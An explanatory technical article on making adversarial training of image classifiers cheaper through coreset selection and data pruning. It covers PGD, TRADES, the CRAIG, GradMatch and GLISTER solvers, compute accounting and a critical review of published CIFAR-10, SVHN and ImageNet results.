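# Coreset selection and data pruning for efficient adversarial training

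## Why is adversarial training expensive, and what would fewer examples save?

Adversarial training makes a machine learning model resistant to inputs that have been altered slightly to fool it. At each training step, a program uses the model's own gradients to alter the training examples in this way, and the model learns from the altered versions. Generating these attacks makes training slow. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning* that it can take up to thirty times as long as training an ordinary model. Coreset selection and data pruning reduce the computation by using less data. A coreset is a subset of the training data, often with a weight on each example, that stands in for the whole. Data pruning removes examples from training, once or repeatedly. Nearly all the experiments so far concern image classifiers, and many use CIFAR-10,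 which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it differs very little from one the model classifies correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a network on adversarial versions of images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped (86.2% error in the better of two trials), because the effects of random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out, while an attack moves every pixel in a harmful direction.

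*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an image z as adversarial for a correctly classified image x if the model gives z a different class, z is a valid image, and the distance between z and x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the budget, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist.

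Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x and y are an image and its label from the data distribution D, δ is the perturbation, and L is the loss, which is high when the model does badly. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which searches for the weights that make this worst loss lowest on average.

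No formula solves the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the answer in small steps:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run the perturbed image through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed amount α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Cut back any change that exceeds ε.
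5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K gradient steps are done.

Each attack step updates the perturbation δ by δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε). After the last step, the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The old perturbation no longer fits the updated model, so the attack has to start again the next time the image comes up. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps and a budget of ε = 8/255. Their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against PGD-20, the same attack with 20 steps.

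Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step predecessor of PGD. It computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the whole budget, giving x + ε · sign(∇L). FGSM takes less computation than PGD but is a weaker attack. The network that kept 45.8% accuracy against PGD-20 kept 56.1% against FGSM.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a method that keeps the attack but changes the loss. Zhang and colleagues split a model's error under attack into two parts: images the model misclassifies even without an attack, and images it classifies correctly that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The TRADES loss has a term for each. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes the largest change in the model's prediction that an attack within the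 budget can cause, and a parameter λ sets its weight.

The field now relies on AutoAttack to measure robustness. Croce and Hein showed that plain PGD can overestimate robustness, because its step size is fixed and because the gradient of the usual loss can vanish when a model is very confident. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically with two other kinds of attack, one of which needs no gradients. On more than 50 published models, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in nearly every case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. An AutoAttack result is therefore stronger evidence that pruning reduces robustness only slightly than a PGD result alone.

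*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer network. With ordinary training, the network had 92.9% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy against PGD-10. Training with PGD-10 takes longer and reduced clean accuracy to 79.4%, but the network then had 50.6% accuracy against PGD-10 and 46.2% against AutoAttack. Training with TRADES gave results within a point of these on all three measures.

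### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs an image through the network to obtain the loss, and a backward pass works back through the layers to obtain gradients. Each attack step needs one of each. The weight update needs one more pair. An example therefore costs K + 1 forward-backward passes every time it comes up, and a whole run costs roughly

passes ≈ (K + 1) × examples × epochs,

where an epoch is one sweep through the training data. Teymourian and colleagues' tally agrees: one pass for ordinary training, two for FGSM, eleven for PGD-10. TRADES with ten steps takes eleven backward passes and twelve forward ones, the extra one being for the clean image.

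With ten attack steps, 50,000 images and 100 epochs, ordinary training needs 5 million passes and adversarial training needs 55 million, 50 million of them for the attack. The table shows how each kind of saving changes the 55 million total. The speedup is the compute used by the full run divided by the compute used by the reduced run.

| Change to the run | Passes (millions) | Speedup, counted in passes |
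|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 1 |
| One attack step in place of ten | 10 | 5.5 |
| 30 epochs in place of 100 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| 15,000 examples in place of 50,000 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| All examples kept, 30% of them attacked | 20 | 2.75 |

Examples and epochs enter the formula in the same way, so 30 epochs on all the data take as much compute as 100 epochs on 30% of it. A method for choosing examples therefore has to do better than stopping sooner. In the last row, a share ρ of the examples undergoes the attack and the rest get one ordinary pass, so the average is 1 + ρK passes per example. This saves less when the attack has few steps. With one-step training, attacking 30% of the examples gives a speedup of only about 1.5, whereas dropping 70% of them gives 3.3.

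Using fewer examples does not shorten training by the same proportion. Kaufmann and colleagues found that training time on CIFAR-10 fell linearly with the amount of data, but half the data took about 18 minutes and the full set took 30, a speedup of 1.7 rather than 2. This is partly because they removed the data only at the third epoch. The gap is much wider in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025), where Ye, Wang and Bhandare attacked a quarter of each batch with ten-step PGD. Based on the number of passes, their run should have been nearly three times as fast. It took 198.5 minutes against 255.6, a speedup of 1.3, although they describe it as nearly twofold. Choosing the examples also takes time, and the steps of an attack cannot run in parallel because, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out, each step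 needs the perturbation from the one before. Attacking fewer examples does not reduce the number of these steps, which probably explains some of the shortfall.

### Fewer steps, fewer epochs, and two kinds of overfitting

Researchers had already greatly reduced the first two factors in the formula before anyone tried to reduce the third. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) combined FGSM with a random starting perturbation, a learning rate schedule that needs fewer epochs, and lower-precision arithmetic in *Fast is better than free*. Their CIFAR-10 model trained in 12 minutes and had 46.1% robust accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255. Seven-step PGD training with the same accelerations took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%.

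One-step training can fail in its own way, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, and often within one, robust accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to about zero, while accuracy against FGSM rises sharply and sometimes exceeds clean accuracy. Of the perturbations within the budget, the model has learned to withstand only the one used in training. Clean accuracy can stay high despite this failure. Without the random start, the FGSM model of Wong and colleagues had 85.2% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy against PGD.

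A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that it fails at larger perturbation budgets, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it only delays the collapse, from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. The outcome also depends on the network. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, random-start FGSM reached 47.2% accuracy against PGD-10 on one 18-layer network and 0.1% on a wider, deeper one. Kaufmann and colleagues used this kind of training in their pruning experiments, so those experiments run the same risk.

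Robust overfitting is a different problem that develops more slowly, and it also affects multi-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) observed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy against PGD-10 at 8/255 reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at a budget of 4/255. Test accuracy rarely declines like this in ordinary training.

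Early stopping, which means saving the model from the point in training when its robust accuracy peaks, worked best of the remedies Rice and colleagues tried. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the published result of TRADES.

This complicates any test of data selection. The last model of a long full-data run is a baseline several points too low, so a method may look better than full training only because it trains less. It also means that cutting epochs can, up to a point, both save time and raise robust accuracy.

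### Three ways to use fewer examples

Kaufmann and colleagues tried to reduce the number of examples because one-step attacks and fast schedules had left little to gain elsewhere. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, also did so because FGSM shortcuts work only for budgets that cap the change to each pixel, whereas a smaller training set works with any attack and any loss, including TRADES.

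The simplest way to use fewer examples is to drop some permanently. Kaufmann and colleagues removed images once, at an early epoch, either at random or according to their loss. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, also fix one subset, keeping the images whose loss changed least, on average over training, in response to small changes in the input. A fixed subset reduces the computation in every later epoch and can be reused for several models. However, the model never sees the discarded images again, even if they would have become useful later.

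Reselection avoids that. Dolatabadi and colleagues choose a weighted subset, train on it for several epochs, and then choose again from the full data using the current model. Researchers often train on all the data first, which is called a warm start, so that the early selections do not depend on an untrained network. Each selection takes extra compute because the method has to build adversarial examples for the whole training set. If one selection takes about as much compute as one full epoch, reselecting every 20 epochs while keeping 30% of the data reduces the speedup in the worked case from 3.3 to about 2.9, and a warm start reduces it further.

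Selective adversarial training, by contrast, keeps every example but attacks only some. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) select 20 to 30% of the images in each batch, run PGD on them, and train on these together with the unaltered rest. They make a new selection for every batch. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) describes a version that selects the images once, by running a simple attack on the whole training set to find those prone to it, and reports training 2 to 3.5 times faster. Because every image stays in training, selective adversarial training could not take less computation than ordinary training on the full data, even with no attacks.

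Computer scientists first used coresets for clustering, in the k-means and k-medians problems, where the aim is to find a small weighted set of points that yields nearly the same clusters as the full data. Later uses included naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Bayesian inference. The general method is to define a criterion for how badly a weighted subset represents the data, then search for the subset and weights that minimize it. When researchers applied coresets to ordinary neural network training, the criterion was often how far the subset's gradient differs from that of the full data. Dolatabadi and colleagues, who describe their work as the first use of coresets in adversarial training, had to add a step because the images a robust model trains on change with the model's weights. Their program attacks the images first, then selects among the results.

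## How can a weighted subset stand in for the full adversarial gradient?

Gradient descent uses the training data only through the gradient of the loss. If a small weighted set of examples has nearly the same total gradient as the whole training set, a step based on the small set changes the model in nearly the same way. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021) brought this idea to adversarial training in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, and Dolatabadi and colleagues later added a convergence theorem and tests on larger networks. Their method looks for the subset and weights that solve

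$$\min_{S\subseteq V,\ \gamma}\ \left\|\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta\Phi_i(\theta)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla_\theta\Phi_j(\theta)\right\|$$

Here V is the whole training set, S is a subset of a fixed size, and γ_j is the weight of example j. Φ_i is the adversarial loss of example i, which is its loss after the worst perturbation within the budget. The gradient error is the distance between the two sums. After finding S and γ, the program runs adversarial training on S alone and multiplies each example's loss by its weight.

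Suppose a model has only two weights, and four training examples have the gradients A = (2, 0), B = (1.8, 0.2), C = (0, 1) and D = (0.2, 0.8). These sum to (4, 2). Keeping A and C, with a weight of 2 each, gives exactly (4, 2). Keeping A and B with the same weights gives (7.6, 0.4), which misses the sum by about 3.9, because A and B are near-duplicates and neither represents C or D well.

### What an error in the gradient costs

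Dolatabadi and colleagues extended a theorem of Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021), whose paper *GRAD-MATCH* deals with ordinary training. Let L be the adversarial loss over the full data, θ* the best possible weights, and Γ_t the gradient error at step t. Assume that the loss is convex in the weights, that its gradient is never longer than σ, and that the weights stay within a distance Δ of θ*. With a learning rate of Δ/(σ√T), T steps of gradient descent on the weighted subsets satisfy

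$$L_{\text{best}}-L(\theta^*)\ \le\ \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}+\Delta\,\bar{\Gamma}$$

Here L_best is the lowest loss at any of the T steps, and Γ̄ is the average of the gradient errors Γ_t. The left side is the shortfall of the best model in the run. The term Δσ/√T is present even when training uses all the data, but it shrinks as training gets longer. More steps do not reduce the other term, ΔΓ̄. With Δ = σ = 1 and an average error of 0.05, the bound is 0.15 after 100 steps and 0.06 after 10,000, and it never falls below 0.05. The gradient error is the selection criterion because it is the part of the bound that depends on which examples the program keeps.

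The proof treats the subset's gradient as the full gradient plus an error. Because the loss is convex, a step along the full gradient makes progress towards θ*. The error can undo at most Γ_t · Δ of that progress, since the weights are never further than Δ from θ*. Adding up the T steps cancels most of the distances, and the average shortfall is at most Δ²/(2αT) + ασ²/2 plus Δ times the average error, where α is the learning rate. The rate given above minimizes the sum of the first two terms. The adversarial version also needs the result that if the loss is convex and Lipschitz (limited in slope) for every fixed perturbation, the maximum over perturbations is too.

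A strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, gives a better bound. The part unrelated to selection then falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T, and errors late in training count for more than early ones. Both bounds assume that the weights γ add up to 1, which makes sense if L is an average over the examples rather than a sum. In the four-gradient example, the weights 2 and 2 become ½ and ½. If a solver fits its weights freely, they may not add up to 1.

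The theorem does not cover neural networks. Their loss is not convex in the weights, so a gradient step may not bring the model closer to θ*, and training can settle at a poor solution even if the gradient error is zero. The theorem also assumes that gradient descent uses the whole subset at each step, and it counts the error at every step. In practice, training uses small batches and often selects a new subset only every 20 epochs, and nothing keeps the error small between selections.

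Even for convex losses, the bound covers only the training data. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey, notes that gradient matching reproduces the training update and that any gain on new data is indirect. This limitation matters more for robust models than for ordinary ones, because robust overfitting widens the gap between training and test accuracy. The theorem gives a reason to try gradient matching, but it doesn't estimate how much robust accuracy a model will lose by training on a given subset.

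### Danskin's theorem and the attack before selection

Computing the gradient of Φ_i is not straightforward, because Φ_i is itself a maximum and the worst perturbation shifts whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, deals with this. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed perturbations δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

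To get the gradient of the robust loss, one finds the worst perturbation, holds it fixed, and takes the ordinary gradient. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and loss −θ(x + δ), with δ between −ε and ε. The worst δ is −ε when θ is positive and +ε when θ is negative, so the robust loss is −θx + ε|θ|. For positive θ, its derivative is −x + ε, which is also the derivative of −θ(x − ε), the loss with δ held fixed at −ε.

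The full gradient in the selection objective is therefore a sum of gradients at attacked images, one for each training image. The solver needs all of these gradients to choose a subset, so the program has to attack the whole training set before each selection. With TRADES, the attack maximises the penalty term instead. The gradient then has one part from the clean loss and two from the penalty, because the penalty depends on the weights through both the clean and the attacked predictions.

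Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to most neural networks. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that common activation functions such as ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, have discontinuous gradients, and that an attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is still useful because it is the true maximum within some smaller set of perturbations, so the gradient there improves the model against an attacker confined to that set. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can mislead if the attack stops far below the maximum. That could affect selection in particular, since Dolatabadi and colleagues, in their PGD runs with a limit on each pixel, selected the CIFAR-10 images with a one-step attack and trained on them with a ten-step one.

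Another problem arises when several perturbations tie for the worst, because a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated that such a step lowers the loss if that gradient is nonzero, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample in which the loss rises at any learning rate.

The single-weight model can fail in the same way. Take x = 0.5, ε = 1 and θ = 0. The loss is zero under every perturbation, so δ = 0 is as much a worst case as any other. The gradient at δ = 0 is −0.5, so a gradient descent step would raise θ. But the robust loss is |θ| − 0.5θ, which increases whether θ rises or falls from 0. Latorre et al. proposed a corrected direction, which raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU with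 batch normalisation, as the ResNets in the coreset experiments do, and current theory does not explain why.

### CRAIG: a greedy cover

Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so coreset methods use approximate solvers. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried two existing solvers for ordinary training, CRAIG and GradMatch, without modifying them.

Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019) introduced CRAIG in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*. It replaces the gradient error with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. Each training example gets a representative in the subset, namely the member with the closest gradient. The weight of a representative is the number of examples it stands for. Writing g_i for the gradient of example i, the triangle inequality gives

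$$\left\|\sum_{i\in V} g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j g_j\right\|\ \le\ \sum_{i\in V}\min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|$$

CRAIG starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the example that most reduces the right-hand side of the bound. Adding a given example helps less as the subset grows, a property called submodularity. For a subset of fixed size, this property guarantees that the greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction.

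In the four-gradient example, A and B are 0.28 apart, and so are C and D. All other distances are at least 1.7. The subsets of two with the lowest error bound therefore contain one of A and B and one of C and D, each with a weight of 2. All four such subsets have a bound of 0.57, but their actual errors differ. A with C and B with D match the sum of all four gradients exactly, while A with D and B with C miss it by 0.57. The bound adds up the distances without regard to direction, so it doesn't account for errors that cancel.

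For some convex models, such as logistic regression, the distance between two examples' inputs limits how far apart their gradients can be, whatever the model's weights. CRAIG can therefore choose its subset once, before training. For deep networks, the subset has to be updated as the model changes.

### GradMatch: orthogonal matching pursuit

GradMatch, the method of Killamsetty and colleagues, works on the gradient error directly and adds a penalty λ‖γ‖² on large weights. It uses a greedy procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit, which *PICore* (2025), a paper on coresets for physics models, sets out in this form:

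1. Start with the full gradient as the residual, the part still to match.
2. Add the example whose gradient has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Refit the weights of all chosen examples by least squares, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the full gradient.
4. Subtract that weighted sum from the full gradient to get the new residual.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the subset is full.

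For the four gradients, the residual starts at (4, 2). The inner products are 8 for A, 7.6 for B, 2 for C and 2.4 for D, so the procedure picks A. Without the penalty, the best weight for A alone is 2, which leaves a residual of (0, 2). B now scores 0.4, against 2 for C and 1.6 for D. The procedure picks C, refits both weights to 2, and matches the sum exactly. Taking the two highest scores from the first round would have selected A and B. Updating the residual avoids this because, once A is chosen, adding B would reduce the residual very little.

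The weight penalty also guards against extreme weights. Without it, least squares can match the sum exactly using only A and B, with weights of −7 and 10. Training on those weights for many epochs would push the model to do worse on A while counting B ten times. *PICore* forbids negative weights as well. Killamsetty and colleagues found that GradMatch performed poorly without the penalty and best with λ = 0.5. However, the penalty makes the match less exact. With λ = 0.5 and a squared error, the weights for A and C become 1.78 and 1.33, and their weighted sum misses (4, 2) by 0.8.

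Killamsetty and colleagues argue that CRAIG may need a larger subset than GradMatch to reach the same error, because it minimises only an upper bound on that error. This is true of the objectives themselves, but the solvers find only approximate minima. GradMatch's solver is guaranteed to achieve at least a fraction 1 − exp(−λ/(λ + kG²)) of the best possible reduction, where k is the subset size and G is an upper limit on the length of any gradient. For λ = 0.5, G = 1 and k = 1,000, that fraction is 0.05%, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

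The better evidence for GradMatch is experimental. In ordinary, non-adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a 30% subset, its batch version with a warm start was about three times as fast as training on the full dataset and lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. It also outperformed CRAIG.

### From the solver to a training run

For example, Dolatabadi and colleagues used TRADES to train ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with a subset fraction of 50% and a 100-epoch schedule.

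1. Train on all the images, with equal weights, for 30 epochs (the warm start).
2. Attack every training image with ten steps, using the current model.
3. Compute an approximate gradient for each attacked image from the last layer of the network.
4. Divide the images into 2,500 batches of 20 and let the solver choose half of the batches, with a weight for each.
5. Train on the chosen batches, attacking their images afresh at every update.
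6. Return to step 2 after 20 epochs.

Killamsetty and colleagues found that the warm start helped most with small subsets, and Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the number of full epochs mattered little, though more were generally better. The warm start does not lengthen the run, because its 30 epochs on all the images replace 60 epochs on half of them. The remaining 40 epochs use half the images each, so the run processes as many images as 50 full epochs. Two or three selections, each taking nearly as long as a full epoch, would bring the total to the equivalent of 52 or 53 full epochs. The measured time was 52% of the full run, so the solver added very little time.

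The full gradient of one image has millions of entries, one for each weight in the network, and comparing these gradients for 50,000 images would take too much time and memory. Both solvers therefore use the gradient at the last layer, which accounts for most of the variation in gradient size between examples. This gradient is taken at the input to the softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities. It equals the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, so it has only ten entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Using it also avoids most of the backward pass in ordinary training. Adversarial selection gains less because each attack step already requires a backward pass through the whole network.

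The last-layer gradient also affects which images get chosen. If the model gives an attacked image of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat, the gradient entry for "cat" is −0.1, compared with −0.8 at 20%. Images that the model classifies correctly and confidently under attack contribute little to the sum, so a solver that ranks by inner product tends to select images on which the model still does badly. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues noticed a similar shift in ordinary training, where CRAIG's CIFAR-10 subsets contained many redundant images at the start and more difficult ones later, such as pictures of only part of an object.

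Choosing whole batches shortens the search. With batches of 20, the solver compares 2,500 candidates instead of 50,000. However, averaging over a batch hides differences between images. If the batches are random, the spread of their average gradients shrinks with the square root of the batch size, to about 22% of the spread between single images for batches of 20 and 9% for batches of 128. Dolatabadi and colleagues used batches of 128 for their larger CIFAR-10 network, so the selection there was probably closer to random.

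*KAKURENBO* (2023), which presents a different way of skipping examples, likewise considers the batch version of GradMatch effective only for small batches. It also objects that the model trains on only the same limited subset between selections, and that collecting the gradients for the solver requires too much communication when training runs on many processors. Selecting more often reduces the first problem but requires extra attacks on the full training set.

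### Results on three image datasets

Dolatabadi and colleagues used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet-100 (100 of ImageNet's classes). WideResNet-28-10 is a 28-layer network with ten times the usual width. On SVHN, the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length (ℓ2) to 80/255. The other runs limit the change to each pixel value (ℓ∞) to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet-100. Robust accuracy is measured against a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts, under the same kind of limit as in training. Each arrow goes from the result with full-data training to the result with the GradMatch subset.

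| Network and data | Training | Subset fraction | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, full data (%) | Robust, CRAIG (%) | Robust, GradMatch (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50% | 85.4 → 83.1 | 44.2 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 344 → 179 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD (ℓ∞) | 50% | 83.1 → 80.7 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 293 → 148 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | PGD (ℓ2) | 30% | 95.3 → 95.6 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 50.4 | 389 → 126 |
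| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50% | 86.8 → 84.5 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 47.8 | 2,060 → 1,032 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD (ℓ∞) | 50% | 86.3 → 83.5 | 45.5 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 2,713 → 1,364 |
| WideResNet-28-10, SVHN | PGD (ℓ2) | 30% | 95.8 → 96.1 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 45.5 | 2,714 → 874 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | TRADES | 50% | 59.9 → 56.5 | 23.7 | 21.8 | 21.9 | 2,366 → 1,360 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-100 | PGD (ℓ∞) | 50% | 67.1 → 65.2 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 855 → 404 |

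Training was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast with half the data and about three times as fast with 30%, close to what the subset fraction alone would give. Clean accuracy fell by about two to three and a half percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 and rose slightly on SVHN. Robust accuracy changed less consistently, from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3.8. Despite the theoretical case for GradMatch, it and CRAIG finished within a point of each other except in two of the WideResNet runs, where GradMatch did better by 4.0 and 2.4 points.

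The gains in robust accuracy need scrutiny, especially the one for ResNet-18 with PGD, where training on the GradMatch subset gave 45.2% and training on the full data gave 41.4%. Dolatabadi and colleagues averaged the ResNet-18 results over five runs, so the gain is probably not due to chance. But 41.4% is low for full-data training. Teymourian and colleagues' 18-layer network, trained with ten-step PGD, had 46.2% accuracy against AutoAttack, which is usually the harder test.

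Dolatabadi and colleagues' figures also suggest a weak baseline. The same kind of network reached 47.5% with their one-step training on all the data, and halving the epochs raised WideResNet's full-data PGD result from 45.5% to 48.9%. Robust overfitting would explain all of this if the baselines are the final models from their runs. It sets in after the first learning-rate cut, which came at epoch 80 of 120 for ResNet-18. From then on, the subset run made about half as many updates as the full run, so it had less opportunity to overfit.

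If overfitting lowered the baselines in other rows too, the small losses in the table understate how much worse training on subsets is. The WideResNet trained with PGD on subsets, for instance, is 3.3 points behind the full-length run but 6.7 points behind the full-data run of half the length. These results show that a robust model can learn from half the data at a time, but they do not separate the effect of gradient matching from that of training less. That would require a comparison with random subsets and shorter runs.

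### Perceptual adversarial training

To test coresets with a different kind of attack, Dolatabadi and colleagues used perceptual adversarial training, which limits how different a perturbation makes the image look rather than how much it changes the pixels. A distance called LPIPS measures this visual difference by comparing the original and perturbed images' activations in another neural network. They trained a ResNet-50 using a fast version of an attack designed for LPIPS.

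On CIFAR-10, training on 40% of the data took 787 minutes with GradMatch and 767 with CRAIG, compared with 1,683 on the full data. Clean accuracy fell from 86.0% to about 83%. Average accuracy against attacks not used in training fell from 48.0% to 46.1% with GradMatch and 46.6% with CRAIG. Average accuracy against two perceptual attacks was much lower, at 15.3% after training on the full data and between 13% and 14% with the subsets.

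The results appear even better on ImageNet-12, a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Training with GradMatch on half the data took about half as long as full training (2,866 minutes against 5,613), and average accuracy against unfamiliar attacks was 53.2% for both. Clean accuracy fell by about four points with GradMatch.

The average hides large changes in opposite directions. Against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels to new positions, GradMatch raised accuracy from 19.3% to 35.8%. Against AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.4%, and against an attack based on JPEG compression it fell from 76.3% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 per pixel fell from 38.0% to 34.1% with GradMatch, about twice the drop in the average.

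## Can examples be chosen by their effect on held-out data?

Gradient matching selects a subset to reproduce the training update of the full data. A more direct approach is to select the examples that would most improve the model on held-out images. *GLISTER* (Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach for ordinary training, and *Less is More* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to adversarial training as Adv-GLISTER. In principle, it could help more in adversarial training because of robust overfitting.

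### Two nested problems

Adv-GLISTER sets aside 10% of the training images as a held-out set H. From the rest, it looks for the subset S of k images that solves

$$\min_{|S|=k}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in H}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta_S,\,x+\delta,\,y),\qquad \theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here θ_S is the robust model trained on S alone, and the sum on the left is its loss on attacked held-out images. Solving this exactly would mean training a robust model on every possible subset. If S contains 30% of 45,000 images, the number of possible subsets has about 12,000 digits.

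Killamsetty and colleagues made the problem affordable with two approximations. They replaced the full training run with a single gradient step from the current weights, so that θ_S becomes θ − η Σ g_j, where g_j is the gradient of example j, η is a learning rate and the sum runs over the subset. They then used a first-order Taylor expansion to estimate how much adding one more example e would change the held-out loss:

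$$\text{change in held-out loss}\ \approx\ -\eta\; g_e\cdot h_S$$

The vector h_S is the gradient of the held-out loss after the step on the examples chosen so far. An example scores highly if training on it moves the weights in a direction that lowers the held-out loss. The program adds the example with the highest score, updates h_S, and repeats until the subset is full. In Adv-GLISTER, the gradients come from attacked images.

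Without the Taylor expansion, GLISTER would have to recompute the loss of every held-out image for every candidate each time it added an example. With 5,000 held-out images and 45,000 candidates, the expansion reduces this work by a factor of about 4,500. Like the gradient-matching solvers, GLISTER uses only last-layer gradients. On deep networks, one selection takes about as long as one training epoch on the full data.

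### How this differs from matching gradients

The four examples used above for gradient matching had gradients A = (2, 0), B = (1.8, 0.2), C = (0, 1) and D = (0.2, 0.8). If the held-out gradient is (1, 3), the scores are 2 for A, 2.4 for B, 3 for C and 2.6 for D. Selection by outcome then ranks C and D highest, whereas gradient matching would keep A and C regardless of the held-out data.

The two methods also disagree when the held-out images resemble the training images. Suppose the held-out gradient is (4, 2), the same as the full training gradient. A and B, which are near-duplicates, then have the highest scores. Gradient matching avoids picking both, but GLISTER still ranks B second when the learning rate is low, because adding A moves the weights only slightly and so barely changes the held-out gradient. The search is working correctly, since A and B have long gradients that point roughly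 the right way and therefore lower the held-out loss most in one step. But the criterion gives less protection against redundant examples than gradient matching does. Killamsetty and colleagues tested versions with an added term that rewards coverage of the training data, or a random term. Both helped, especially with larger subsets.

Like GLISTER, GRAD-MATCH can use held-out data, because Killamsetty and colleagues designed it to match either the training gradient or the validation gradient. The more basic difference is that GLISTER rewards a large dot product between gradients, while GRAD-MATCH rewards a small distance between them.

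The theory is similar too. The GLISTER paper proves that the held-out loss falls at every step if the subset's gradient never points against the held-out gradient and the learning rate is small enough. Its convergence bound has one term that shrinks with the number of steps and another that depends on the angle between the two gradients. The proof assumes that the held-out loss has no sharp bends, but the loss under attack can have them, as the single-weight example in the previous section showed.

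The main practical weakness of this approach is that it depends on the held-out set. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* warns that GLISTER can overfit to a small or biased held-out set, and that its subsets may not carry over to other random seeds or architectures. Held-out images are also unavailable for training.

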